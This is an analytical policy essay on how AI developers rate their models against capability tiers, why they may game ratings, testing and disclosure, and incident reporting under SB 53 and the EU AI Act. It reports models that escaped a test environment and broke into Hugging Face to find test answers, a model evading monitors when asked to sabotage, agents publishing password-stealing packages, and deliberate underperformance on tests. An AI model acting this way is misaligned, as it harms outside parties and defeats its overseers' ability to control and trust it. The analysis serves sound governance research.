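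*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) agrees that developers could game perplexity. Its deliberately silly example is a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives that letter a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this immediately, but subtler changes would be harder to judge. A company might change how it divides text into fragments, or train the model to predict several words at once, and it could have good technical reasons for either.

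They still favour a limit. They expect auditors to catch the worst cases and companies to improve the standard over time. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden. That would make cheating harder than Kaplan assumes, if the auditors were competent and had full access. Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would judge whether a company had kept to the limit.

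## Capability ratings and disputes over which tier a model belongs in

AI companies already use capability thresholds, and each company judges its own models against them. Once people agree on which operations to count toward a compute total, anyone with the records will reach the same number. A capability rating depends more on the developer's judgment, because the developer chooses the tests, decides how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance, and interprets the written description of each tier.

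Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), each model first takes a set of automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI fixed in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a tier. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can judge that the model has or has not reached the tier, or order a deeper study. The scores do not bind the group, because the framework also calls for "holistic judgment". OpenAI's top management then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

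### How much a score depends on the tester

One of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests is the Cyber Range, a set of simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time. Its chance of passing is then

1 − 0.95^16 = 0.56

A model with a 5% chance of passing a test in a single try would have a 96% chance of passing at least once in 64 independent tries, so the result depends on how much computation the tester is willing to use. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its framework, which treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

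The choice of scenarios matters too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model released that February, gives results for 15 scenarios. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of them, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released three months earlier, passed nine. But two of the three additional passes came from four scenarios that OpenAI had just added. On the other 11, the newer model passed ten and the older one nine.

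Testers also have to decide how to score a refusal. On a biology test described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the model scored 77%, just under the experts' 80%, but it beat them if refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI counts refusals as correct when it assigns a tier, which is cautious because a user might find a way around them. A model can also deliberately underperform on a test, so even a careful tester may rate it too low.

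A model's rating also depends on how the developer combines test results. OpenAI considers a High rating in cybersecurity only if a model reaches the indicative thresholds on three separate tests. If a model with the capability had an 80% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass all three only 51% of the time. If a single pass were enough, the developer would catch it 99% of the time, but would also place more models without the capability in the higher tier.

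A developer can make all these choices honestly and still lean towards the cheaper answer. Let q be the probability, in the company's view, that a model has the dangerous capability. F is again the cost of crossing the threshold, and L is what the company would lose in fines, lawsuits and trust if it chose the lower tier and turned out to be wrong. On money alone, the company should choose the higher tier when

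q > F / L

Suppose L is $100 million. If the higher tier costs $10 million, the company should accept it once the probability passes 10%, which would look like a precautionary designation. If the tier costs $80 million, the company should wait until it is 80% sure. If the tier costs more than $100 million, no test result would justify accepting it. The same company could therefore seem cautious about one tier and stubborn about another without changing how it reads the evidence.

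### OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI defines High capability in cybersecurity as removing the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking. A model can do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important security flaws. In November 2025, OpenAI decided that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not meet this definition. The model's results on a set of professional hacking puzzles were strong but below the indicative threshold. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known kinds of flaws in web applications, it made too many mistakes to be as consistent as OpenAI thought a large attack would require. The Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating and called for harder tests and faster work on safeguards. OpenAI said it expected models to reach High soon.

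Irregular, an outside security laboratory, supported the lower rating. It found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about as capable as the older GPT-5 or slightly less so. The newer model solved none of six hard challenges, while GPT-5 had solved one. But this evidence is limited because Irregular had not had time to make full use of compaction, a feature that lets the model keep working after it fills its short-term memory. OpenAI credited compaction with much of the model's improvement on the company's own tests.

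Three months later, GPT-5.3-Codex reached the indicative thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI treated it as High while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model belonged in that tier. Both times, OpenAI ruled out High if a model failed any of the tests, and treated the model as High if it passed them all because the company could no longer rule that tier out.

It is less clear how much had changed between the models. On the hacking puzzles, GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had rated below High. On CVE-Bench it scored 90% to the predecessor's 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, and chance would often produce a gap that small. The improvement was clearer on the Cyber Range, from eight scenarios to 12, including one in which the model analysed an unfamiliar program without the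 hints that earlier models had needed.

Irregular's results do not match the tiers. GPT-5.2 Thinking, another model rated below High, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category.

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.2 Thinking (below High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (High) |
|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 100% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 53% |

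Irregular ran the two models with different software, which may explain the gap. Either way, both models were close enough to the threshold that a reasonable evaluator could have put them on the same side of it.

By then OpenAI had also spent months building the safeguards that a High model needs before release, including identity checks for some users and a monitoring system that blocks dangerous requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a general way around one of these safeguards in about ten hours. But the safeguards were ready, so the rating did not delay the release.

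### A complaint under California's law

For models in the High cybersecurity tier, OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards against misalignment (behaviour that goes against what the developer intended) before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework describes.

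The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, this could become the first test of the law, and penalties might run into millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out many successive actions without human direction. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

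OpenAI used the words "in conjunction with" in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition. A separate table supports OpenAI's reading, because it lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy in any High model. But if that table covered the whole requirement, the cybersecurity entry would not have needed to mention misalignment. The Midas Project's reading is more natural, though not the only possible one.

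The factual question was whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. But some evidence in the system card supported the view that the model did have it. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. Neither finding proves that the model could carry out a severe attack by itself, as the framework's definition requires.

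OpenAI thus used two standards of proof for the same model. It applied the safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity because it could not rule that capability out. It could not rule out long-range autonomy with any confidence either, but it cited a lack of evidence and did not apply the extra safeguards, which were still under development. The cybersecurity safeguards were already ready. The formula above predicts this difference in treatment when F is low for one duty and high for another.

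In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework includes practices the law does not require. If regulators accept the new document as the one SB 53 refers to, a dispute over the Preparedness Framework's wording would carry less legal risk.

### Models that broke out of a test

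The next dispute concerned Critical, the top tier. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

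On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and an unreleased research model, which did most of the damage.

Several outside experts thought the research model had reached Critical. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes Calvin as saying it looked "awfully like" a model that met the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed, but noted that the wording left room for dispute because it was unclear whether the flaws the model had used covered "all severity levels". Someone could argue that the model would also need to find flaws giving full control of a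 computer's operating system. That objection applies only to the first description, since the second does not mention severity. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating but promised a technical report.

The report came out on 26 August. OpenAI described the research model as "highly capable" and similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, without placing it in a tier. But on 25 July it had already stopped all training and use of that model and the models derived from it. For the research model, OpenAI therefore did more than a Critical rating would have required, without publicly accepting the rating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concentrates on an earlier decision. After a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

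### Astra and the meaning of "halt"

OpenAI was more forthcoming about its next major model, Astra, which was not involved in the breach. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion the company had reached the night before. OpenAI paused only the activities that did not yet meet its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns.

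OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and that monitoring added about 20% to the computation used by the monitored models. However, the two-week pause was a response to the breach, and OpenAI was tightening its security because of both the breach and the possible Critical rating, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay and extra computation came from the possible rating.

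The large training run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical definition. OpenAI's testers had watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combine them into a working attack. The company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first saying that it could not rule out Critical.

OpenAI's handling of the rating is evidence that developers will not always resist the highest tier. The company announced that its model might belong there before it had finished testing and before all the safeguards were in place. It also confirmed the rating when it could have kept calling it precautionary.

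But a Critical rating is less severe than "halt further development" suggests. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI itself has specified the safeguards, and OpenAI also decides whether they are sufficient. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August, after Astra's first test results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break rules without such instructions.

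### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic made a similar precautionary choice earlier, in biology. Its safety policy groups safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which added stronger protection against theft of the model and filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic's announcement, said the company had not determined whether the model needed these safeguards, but could no longer rule out the need as it had for earlier models. The company did rule out the need for ASL-4.

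The safeguards were ready here too, partly because Anthropic had relaxed the requirements about a week before the release. The revised policy no longer required ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. A developer that can rewrite its own rules can lower F and then accept the higher tier.

OpenAI has also changed what its tiers require. Before April 2025, it said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the new framework, OpenAI might release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework would require OpenAI to announce the change, show that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

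Anthropic's 2026 ratings follow the same pattern. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower biology threshold, which concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. These ratings are consistent with the theory that companies avoid tiers with stricter obligations, but an honest company would give the same ratings if its models were between the two thresholds.

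### Do developers resist only the tiers they can't afford?

| Case | Developer's decision | State of the safeguards | Fits the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, High in cybersecurity | Not reached | Still under development | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 | Accepted without proof | Ready at release | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity | Accepted without proof | Ready at release | Yes |
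| GPT-5.3-Codex, long-range autonomy | Not shown | Still under development | Yes |
| Research model in the breach, Critical | No tier given in the technical report's description | None could have made the model releasable soon | Unclear, since OpenAI stopped work anyway |
| Astra, Critical | Possible rating announced, then confirmed | Incomplete at first, ready within a month | Partly |

The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Models and safeguards both improve over time, so a later model is more likely to deserve a high rating and to have safeguards ready. High ratings and ready safeguards would therefore tend to appear together even if cost had no influence on ratings. GPT-5.3-Codex performed better than earlier models on the Cyber Range, and by September, Astra's abilities were hard to deny. A better test would be a model that clearly passed its tests while the safeguards were far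 from ready. Astra comes closest, and OpenAI reported it promptly.

Vague wording explains some of the disputes over tiers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary on the 2025 version, had already described the High definition in cybersecurity as vague and the Critical one as extremely high. People can disagree about a phrase such as "all severity levels" without a financial motive. But a company that writes its own definitions can also make them more precise, and it has less reason to if the ambiguity benefits it. OpenAI clarified the autonomy condition in the same document that announced the affected release.

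Concern for its reputation can lead a company to favor either a higher or a lower tier. Customers may take a High or Critical rating as a sign that a model is exceptionally capable, which may help sales. After the breach, OpenAI would have found it harder to persuade people that a stronger model was below Critical. A company worried about seeming reckless would have a large L in the formula, so it would accept a higher tier on weaker evidence.

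SB 53 also adds to L, because it penalises misleading statements about compliance. But it gives companies a reason to promise less. Johnston described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it, so a developer that fears a penalty for breaking a strict promise can replace it with a looser one.

The cases give moderate support to the view that developers ask for more proof when they are not ready to meet a duty. The two standards of proof for GPT-5.3-Codex are the best evidence, because the model, company and date were the same for both. The cases don't show that developers refuse to admit a model has reached a tier that would stop their work. That claim remains untested, because no tier has yet forced a company to shelve a model it intended to sell.

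No provider appears to have publicly used the EU procedure for rebutting the presumption of systemic risk, though some may have done so privately because it involves confidential business information. Leading companies have little to gain from the procedure, since they would have to argue that a model they advertise as one of the best is weaker than its rivals. A smaller company with an inefficient model would have a better case. If the Commission designates a model despite the provider's arguments, the provider can ask it to reconsider after six months, giving new reasons.

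### Exam marks and fuel economy

Researchers have measured this kind of influence in fields with many more ratings. Until 2011, teachers in New York graded their own schools' Regents exams, which students must pass to graduate from high school. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) found far fewer students than expected just below the pass marks and far more at or just above them. Teachers had raised about 40% of the scores near those cutoffs.

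The teachers most likely raised scores to help students who had nearly passed. Money and school ratings do not seem to have been the motive, since manipulation was common whether or not a school faced such pressure. A raised score increased a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but reduced the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10 points. The excess of barely passing scores disappeared after the state stopped schools from regrading papers just below the pass mark and New York City moved grading away from the students' own schools.

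An AI company's evaluators are in a similar position to those teachers. They know the model and where the threshold is, and they work with people whose release date depends on the result. They could give a borderline model the benefit of the doubt even if nobody asked them to. But a researcher could not detect this the way Dee and colleagues did, because there are only a few ratings a year.

The American "gas guzzler" tax on inefficient cars is a commercial example. The tax rises in jumps as fuel economy falls. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car Notches*, found unusually many models just on the lower-tax side of the jumps and unusually few just on the other side. A manufacturer can move a car across a jump with a small design change, so the pattern mostly reflects real changes to the cars, but these changes save very little fuel.

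European carmakers went further and changed what the test measured. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, found that the gap between official ratings and the fuel drivers actually used grew sharply after the EU began to limit carbon emissions from new cars. The fine increased with each gram by which a company's average exceeded its target, so the rules had no large cliff. Firms will therefore game a measurement even when the penalty is graduated, if changing the test result is cheaper than improving the product.

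Reynaert and Sallee also estimated that car buyers gained on balance, because gaming made the rules cheaper to meet and carmakers passed on some of the savings through lower prices. A lenient rating might benefit an AI model's users in the same way. But most people at risk from a cyberattack or a biological weapon are not its customers, so lower prices would not compensate them.

### Would independent evaluators help?

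New York solved its problem by giving the papers to graders with no connection to the students. The closest equivalent for AI is to have outsiders test the models. In its June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic recommended that every large developer regularly hire at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreement with the company's conclusions.

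If developers choose and pay their evaluators, they may look for lenient ones. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". It proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on their rigour and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could pay evaluators, so that none would depend on pleasing a particular client.

Good evidence for a similar arrangement comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a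 fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may have been just as important, and they are harder to copy for AI. Two inspectors measuring the same chimney can expect similar readings, but two competent evaluators can reach different results on the same model because one had more time or found a better way to prompt it.

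Independent evaluators can still underestimate a model. Irregular had no need to flatter OpenAI when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, yet its results probably understated the model's ability because it ran short of time. METR spent two weeks on the same model and also may not have made full use of compaction. A randomly assigned evaluator might know less about a developer's systems than one that had worked with the developer for years. A law that requires outside evaluation should therefore also set a minimum amount of time, access and computing power. Anthropic's proposal goes partway by letting an agency object if an evaluator had too little time or access.

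There are also few independent evaluators to choose from, and Anthropic acknowledges that the field is not yet mature. Random assignment among three or four groups that know the companies well would offer limited protection, and some groups may be good at biology but not at cybersecurity. Each additional group with access to a model without its usual safeguards is also another place from which someone could steal or misuse it, so Anthropic would require evaluators to meet security standards too.

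Under Anthropic's proposal, the developer would still write the risk assessment, and the evaluator would publish an opinion on it. Under one enforcement option, an agency could seek fines or limits on further releases if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would create another sharp threshold at the evaluator's conclusion, and a developer close to it would have a strong incentive to argue over the wording. Randomly assigning evaluators would help most here, because an evaluator that refused to soften its conclusion would not lose the next contract.

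## Whether steep consequences discourage testing and candid reporting

An outside evaluator can judge only the tests that someone runs and the results it sees. The disputes over OpenAI's ratings began with test results and incidents that the company itself had disclosed. A developer could avoid a higher tier more quietly by not testing for the dangerous ability, or by testing and withholding the result. If it does report the result, it still decides how alarming to make it sound. A rule that improves one of these choices (whether to test, whether to report and how to describe the result) can make another worse.

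### When reporting pays

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can carry out serious cyberattacks. If it tells the regulator, it takes on duties that cost R. If it keeps quiet, there is a probability p that the regulator finds out anyway and imposes a penalty S. A developer that cares only about money reports when

R < pS

Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer must take on duties costing $100 million if it reports that its model has crossed a risk threshold. If it conceals the result, it has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $200 million, so the expected penalty is $40 million. That is less than the cost of the duties, so the developer keeps quiet. If the duties came in steps and the first cost only $10 million, it would report, because reporting would then cost less than the expected penalty.

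Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, derive the same condition for people who have done something harmful and can either confess or risk being caught. They show that inviting confessions saves money without weakening deterrence. Imagine 100 companies, 30 of which have broken a rule, and a regulator that inspects 20% of them at $1 million per inspection. Without confessions, it carries out 20 inspections for $20 million. If it sets the charge for confessing equal to the expected penalty for staying silent, all 30 offenders confess, and it needs to inspect only 20% of the other 70. That is 14 inspections for $14 million, and offenders still pay as much on average as before.

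The model assumes that people know their chance of being caught, that inspections always uncover the truth, and that the charge for confessing only transfers money from the offender to the state. The last assumption fits AI badly because the $100 million would pay for safeguards. With a $10 million first step, the regulator gets its report, but the public gets less protection until the later steps apply. Kaplow and Shavell also set the charge equal to the expected penalty because a lower charge would make the harmful act cheaper. A developer has less reason to avoid building a dangerous model if it expects to pay $10 million than if it expects to pay $40 million.

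Lawmakers could leave the duties at $100 million and make concealment more expensive. In the example, reporting would cost less than concealment if the chance of discovery rose above 50% or the penalty rose above $500 million. But the fines in current American laws are far smaller. Illinois can charge at most $3 million for a repeat violation. At a 20% chance of discovery, the expected fine is $600,000, so on fines alone, concealing even the $10 million step would be cheaper than reporting it. The FRONTIER Act would come closer, because its $1 million daily fine would reach $200 million after 200 days. Lawsuits, lost customers and employees who might talk also discourage concealment, and under the state laws they probably matter more than the fines.

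A developer that plans ahead will also consider the cost of later steps. Suppose those steps cost another $90 million, and reporting now raises the chance of having to take them by g. The full expected cost of reporting is then 10 + 90g million dollars, which is less than the expected penalty of $40 million only if g is less than one third.

If the first report makes the later steps certain, and nothing else would have triggered them, g is 1. Reporting then costs the full $100 million, and making the first step small doesn't reduce that. Postponing the later steps doesn't help much either, because a company that discounts future costs by 20% a year would report only if those steps were more than six years away. The objection fails when the later steps are likely anyway, perhaps because the next model will be obviously dangerous or an outside evaluator will soon find the same ability. If the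 later steps already have an 80% chance of happening, g can be at most 0.2, and reporting costs no more than $28 million.

Small first steps therefore work best on developers whose secrets would come out anyway and worst on those that could hide a danger for years, which are the ones a regulator most needs to hear from. Legislators could reduce g by making each later step depend on new evidence instead of on the first report. Even so, a regulator will look harder at a company after receiving a worrying report from it, and few people would object to that.

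### When it pays not to know

A developer that never tests has nothing to report. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, and the test costs $1 million. If the developer finds the danger, it will choose whichever is cheaper, reporting or concealing. The expected cost of testing, in millions of dollars, is therefore

1 + 0.3 × (the smaller of R and pS)

Testing also has benefits for the developer, which can fix flaws before they embarrass it. The table assumes that these are worth $20 million.

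| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected penalty for concealment | Expected cost of testing | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | $100 million | $40 million | $13 million | Tests, and hides a bad result |
| Cliff, with the penalty tripled | $100 million | $120 million | $31 million | Does not test |
| Small first step | $10 million | $40 million | $4 million | Tests, and reports a bad result |

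Tripling the penalty makes concealment unprofitable, but it also leaves the developer worse off if it finds a danger, so it stops looking for one. The regulator receives no report at either penalty level under a sharp threshold. With the higher penalty, the developer doesn't know about the danger either and can't fix it.

This result assumes that an untested model stays out of the higher tier. If the law placed every untested model in that tier, a developer that did not test would pay $100 million, and testing would be cheaper under all three rules. The EU's presumption about models above 10^25 operations works somewhat like this, since the provider has to produce evidence to rebut it. Under such a law, steep duties encourage testing, but they also give the developer a strong reason to want a reassuring result.

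### Why silence does not always give a company away

Economists once had reason to think that companies would reveal bad news without any legal duty. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) is the classic source of this argument, known as *unravelling*, and Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year. Suppose four companies have tested their models and found risk scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40. If all four keep quiet, outsiders assume each has the average score, 25. The companies with scores of 10 and 20 look better if they publish, so they do. Outsiders now assume that the two silent companies average 35, which gives the company with a score of 30 a reason to publish. Only the company with a score of 40 is left, and outsiders can identify it as the worst because it is the only one still silent.

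The argument holds only if outsiders know that every company has tested, and if companies can prove their results at no cost and gain from being thought safer. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) drops the first condition. In its model, companies decide whether to pay for a test, and buyers can't tell a company that never tested from one that is hiding a bad result. Suppose half the companies in the example had not tested, and their true scores also averaged 25. If the tested companies with scores of 30 and 40 stay silent, the average for all silent companies is about 28. The company with a score of 30 looks safer by saying nothing, so the unravelling stops there.

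A legal duty to disclose would reveal those hidden results, but Polinsky and Shavell prove that it would also lead fewer companies to test. Suppose a company earns $25 million if buyers know that its product is harmless and $9 million if they know that it is dangerous. Both are equally likely, and if buyers know only that, the company earns $16 million. If the company must publish whatever it finds, it earns an average of $17 million by testing, so the test is worth only $1 million to it.

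Now suppose companies may withhold their results, and half of them test. Buyers realise that some silent companies are hiding bad results, so they put the chance that a silent company's product is dangerous at two-thirds, and a silent company earns about $13.4 million. A company that tests can publish a good result and earn $25 million, or stay silent and earn the same as any other silent company. Testing is now worth $5.8 million. If the test costs $3 million, the company will run it only if it may withhold a bad result.

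In their model, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers all the bad news that companies have. Under voluntary disclosure, companies test more and so find more good news, which helps buyers who would otherwise have avoided a safe product. The same holds if companies are liable only for carelessness. If they must compensate every victim regardless of care, buyers no longer mind the risk and the disclosure rule makes no difference.

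The case for letting companies withhold test results is much weaker for dangerous AI abilities. As with lenient ratings, most of the people at risk are not customers, and a regulator mainly wants the bad results, which companies withhold when disclosure is voluntary. The warning that required disclosure can discourage testing still applies, because a bad result hurts the developer whether it reduces sales or brings new obligations.

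Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had concluded instead that sellers who are free to keep quiet acquire too much information, and that requiring them to disclose it is desirable. The two models differ over whether a company gains more or less from testing than society does. AI developers bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they are more likely to test too little.

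One remedy is to require the test as well as the report. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a disclosure duty would do no damage if the government could perfectly control testing, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test how their products resist a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic. Similarly, a developer that must run a cyberattack test can run it for an afternoon when the model would have needed a week to succeed.

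### Responding less steeply to scores that companies can improve

Once a developer has tested and decided to report, it can still make the result look better than it should. A regulator that reacts strongly to each point of a score gives companies more reason to do this, and the score then contains less information. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how strongly to react. In a simple version of their model, a company has a true safety score and some skill at gaming, and the regulator sees only

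reported score = true score + β × gaming skill

where β is how much lighter the company's duties become for each extra point it reports. The regulator wants the duties to match the true score. In their worked example, true scores and gaming skill vary equally and have no connection with each other.

A regulator that ignored gaming would set β at 1. If it then kept re-estimating the relationship from new data while companies kept adjusting, β would settle at about 0.68. Frankel and Kartik prove that the regulator does better by committing to a flatter response, in this case 0.59. Lowering β from 0.68 to 0.59 raises the share of variation in reported scores that true safety accounts for from 68% to 74%, and reduces the average squared error in the duties by about 9%.

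This is because at β = 0.68 the regulator is already making the best use of the data it has. Reacting slightly less to scores barely worsens the match between duties and safety, much as a small change near the flat top of the profit curve in the compute model barely reduces profit, while gaming falls immediately. But the regulator has to keep its promise to react less. Once companies have sent in their more honest scores, it could match duties to safety more closely by raising β to 0.74, and companies that expected this would go back to gaming.

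The result requires companies to differ in their skill at gaming, because a regulator could subtract inflation that was the same for all of them. It also requires that the inflation bring no real benefit. A steeper response may be better if the effort behind a higher score makes the product safer, or if the regulator cares about the skill itself. Frankel and Kartik consider only straight-line rules, so they do not compare a cliff with a slope. Their work gives a reason to expect poor information from cliffs, where a single point can change a company's obligations sharply, but it doesn't prove that several small steps would do better.

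*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies a yes-or-no approval decision in which the regulator can use any test. The developer wants approval and can fake its score, at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. The best test has a pass mark above the level the regulator actually requires. Suppose the regulator wants to approve every model with a true safety score of at least 60, approval is worth $100 million to the developer, and each point of faking costs $5 million. The regulator should set the pass mark at 80. A developer with a true score of 70 will spend $50 million to reach it, while one at 55 won't try because faking would cost $125 million, more than approval is worth. Every safe model passes and no unsafe one does, but the safe models with true scores below 80 pass by faking.

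If the test's scale stopped at 75, this would no longer work. A developer with a true score of 58 could reach the top of the scale for $85 million and come out $15 million ahead. The regulator should then give a model that scores 58 a 15% chance of approval, which makes honesty just as profitable as faking. For models slightly below the required level, the chance would fall with the score, reaching zero at 55. This is a good argument that graduated consequences can make companies more honest, but it requires the regulator to knowingly approve some unsafe models. That might be acceptable for car emissions, one of the applications Perez-Richet and Skreta discuss, but it is hard to accept for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

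Both results weaken when faking has little downside. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that if it has none, no test gives the regulator useful information unless the regulator can also detect the faking. Underpowered testing of an AI model has very little downside for a developer, so the ability to check how it ran its tests may matter more than how steeply the duties rise. More intensive testing can also invite manipulation. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an examiner who repeatedly tests someone before deciding whether to hire them, and finds that the need to deter cheating limits how informative each test can be. An examiner who can't commit to a plan either decides correctly after a harmful delay or decides at once and risks a mistake.

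### Incident reports under current AI laws

Laws already require AI developers to report some accidents, and these requirements were first seriously tested in 2026. In July, OpenAI told the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI models, that its models had broken into Hugging Face. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the law may not have clearly required OpenAI to report this.

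Article 55 of the AI Act makes providers of models with systemic risk report any "serious incident" without undue delay. Legislators defined that term for finished AI products before they added the rules on models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the break-in, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding.

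It is also unclear which models the reporting duty covers. The Act mostly applies to models on the European market, and the research model that did most of the damage was for internal use. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released while the incident was under way, also took part, which gave the company a clearer reason to report. A company might never report an incident to the AI Office if it involved only unreleased models.

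OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. All these incidents affected outsiders who could have noticed them, so a lower chance of discovery does not obviously explain why OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach but not the May incident. The Hugging Face breach was also much more serious.

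California's SB 53 has narrower triggers. It requires a report on stolen model weights (the files that make up a trained model) or a loss of control over a model only if the incident leads to death or injury. Another category begins at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The only trigger that doesn't require physical harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls. It applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, a judgement the developer would have to make about itself.

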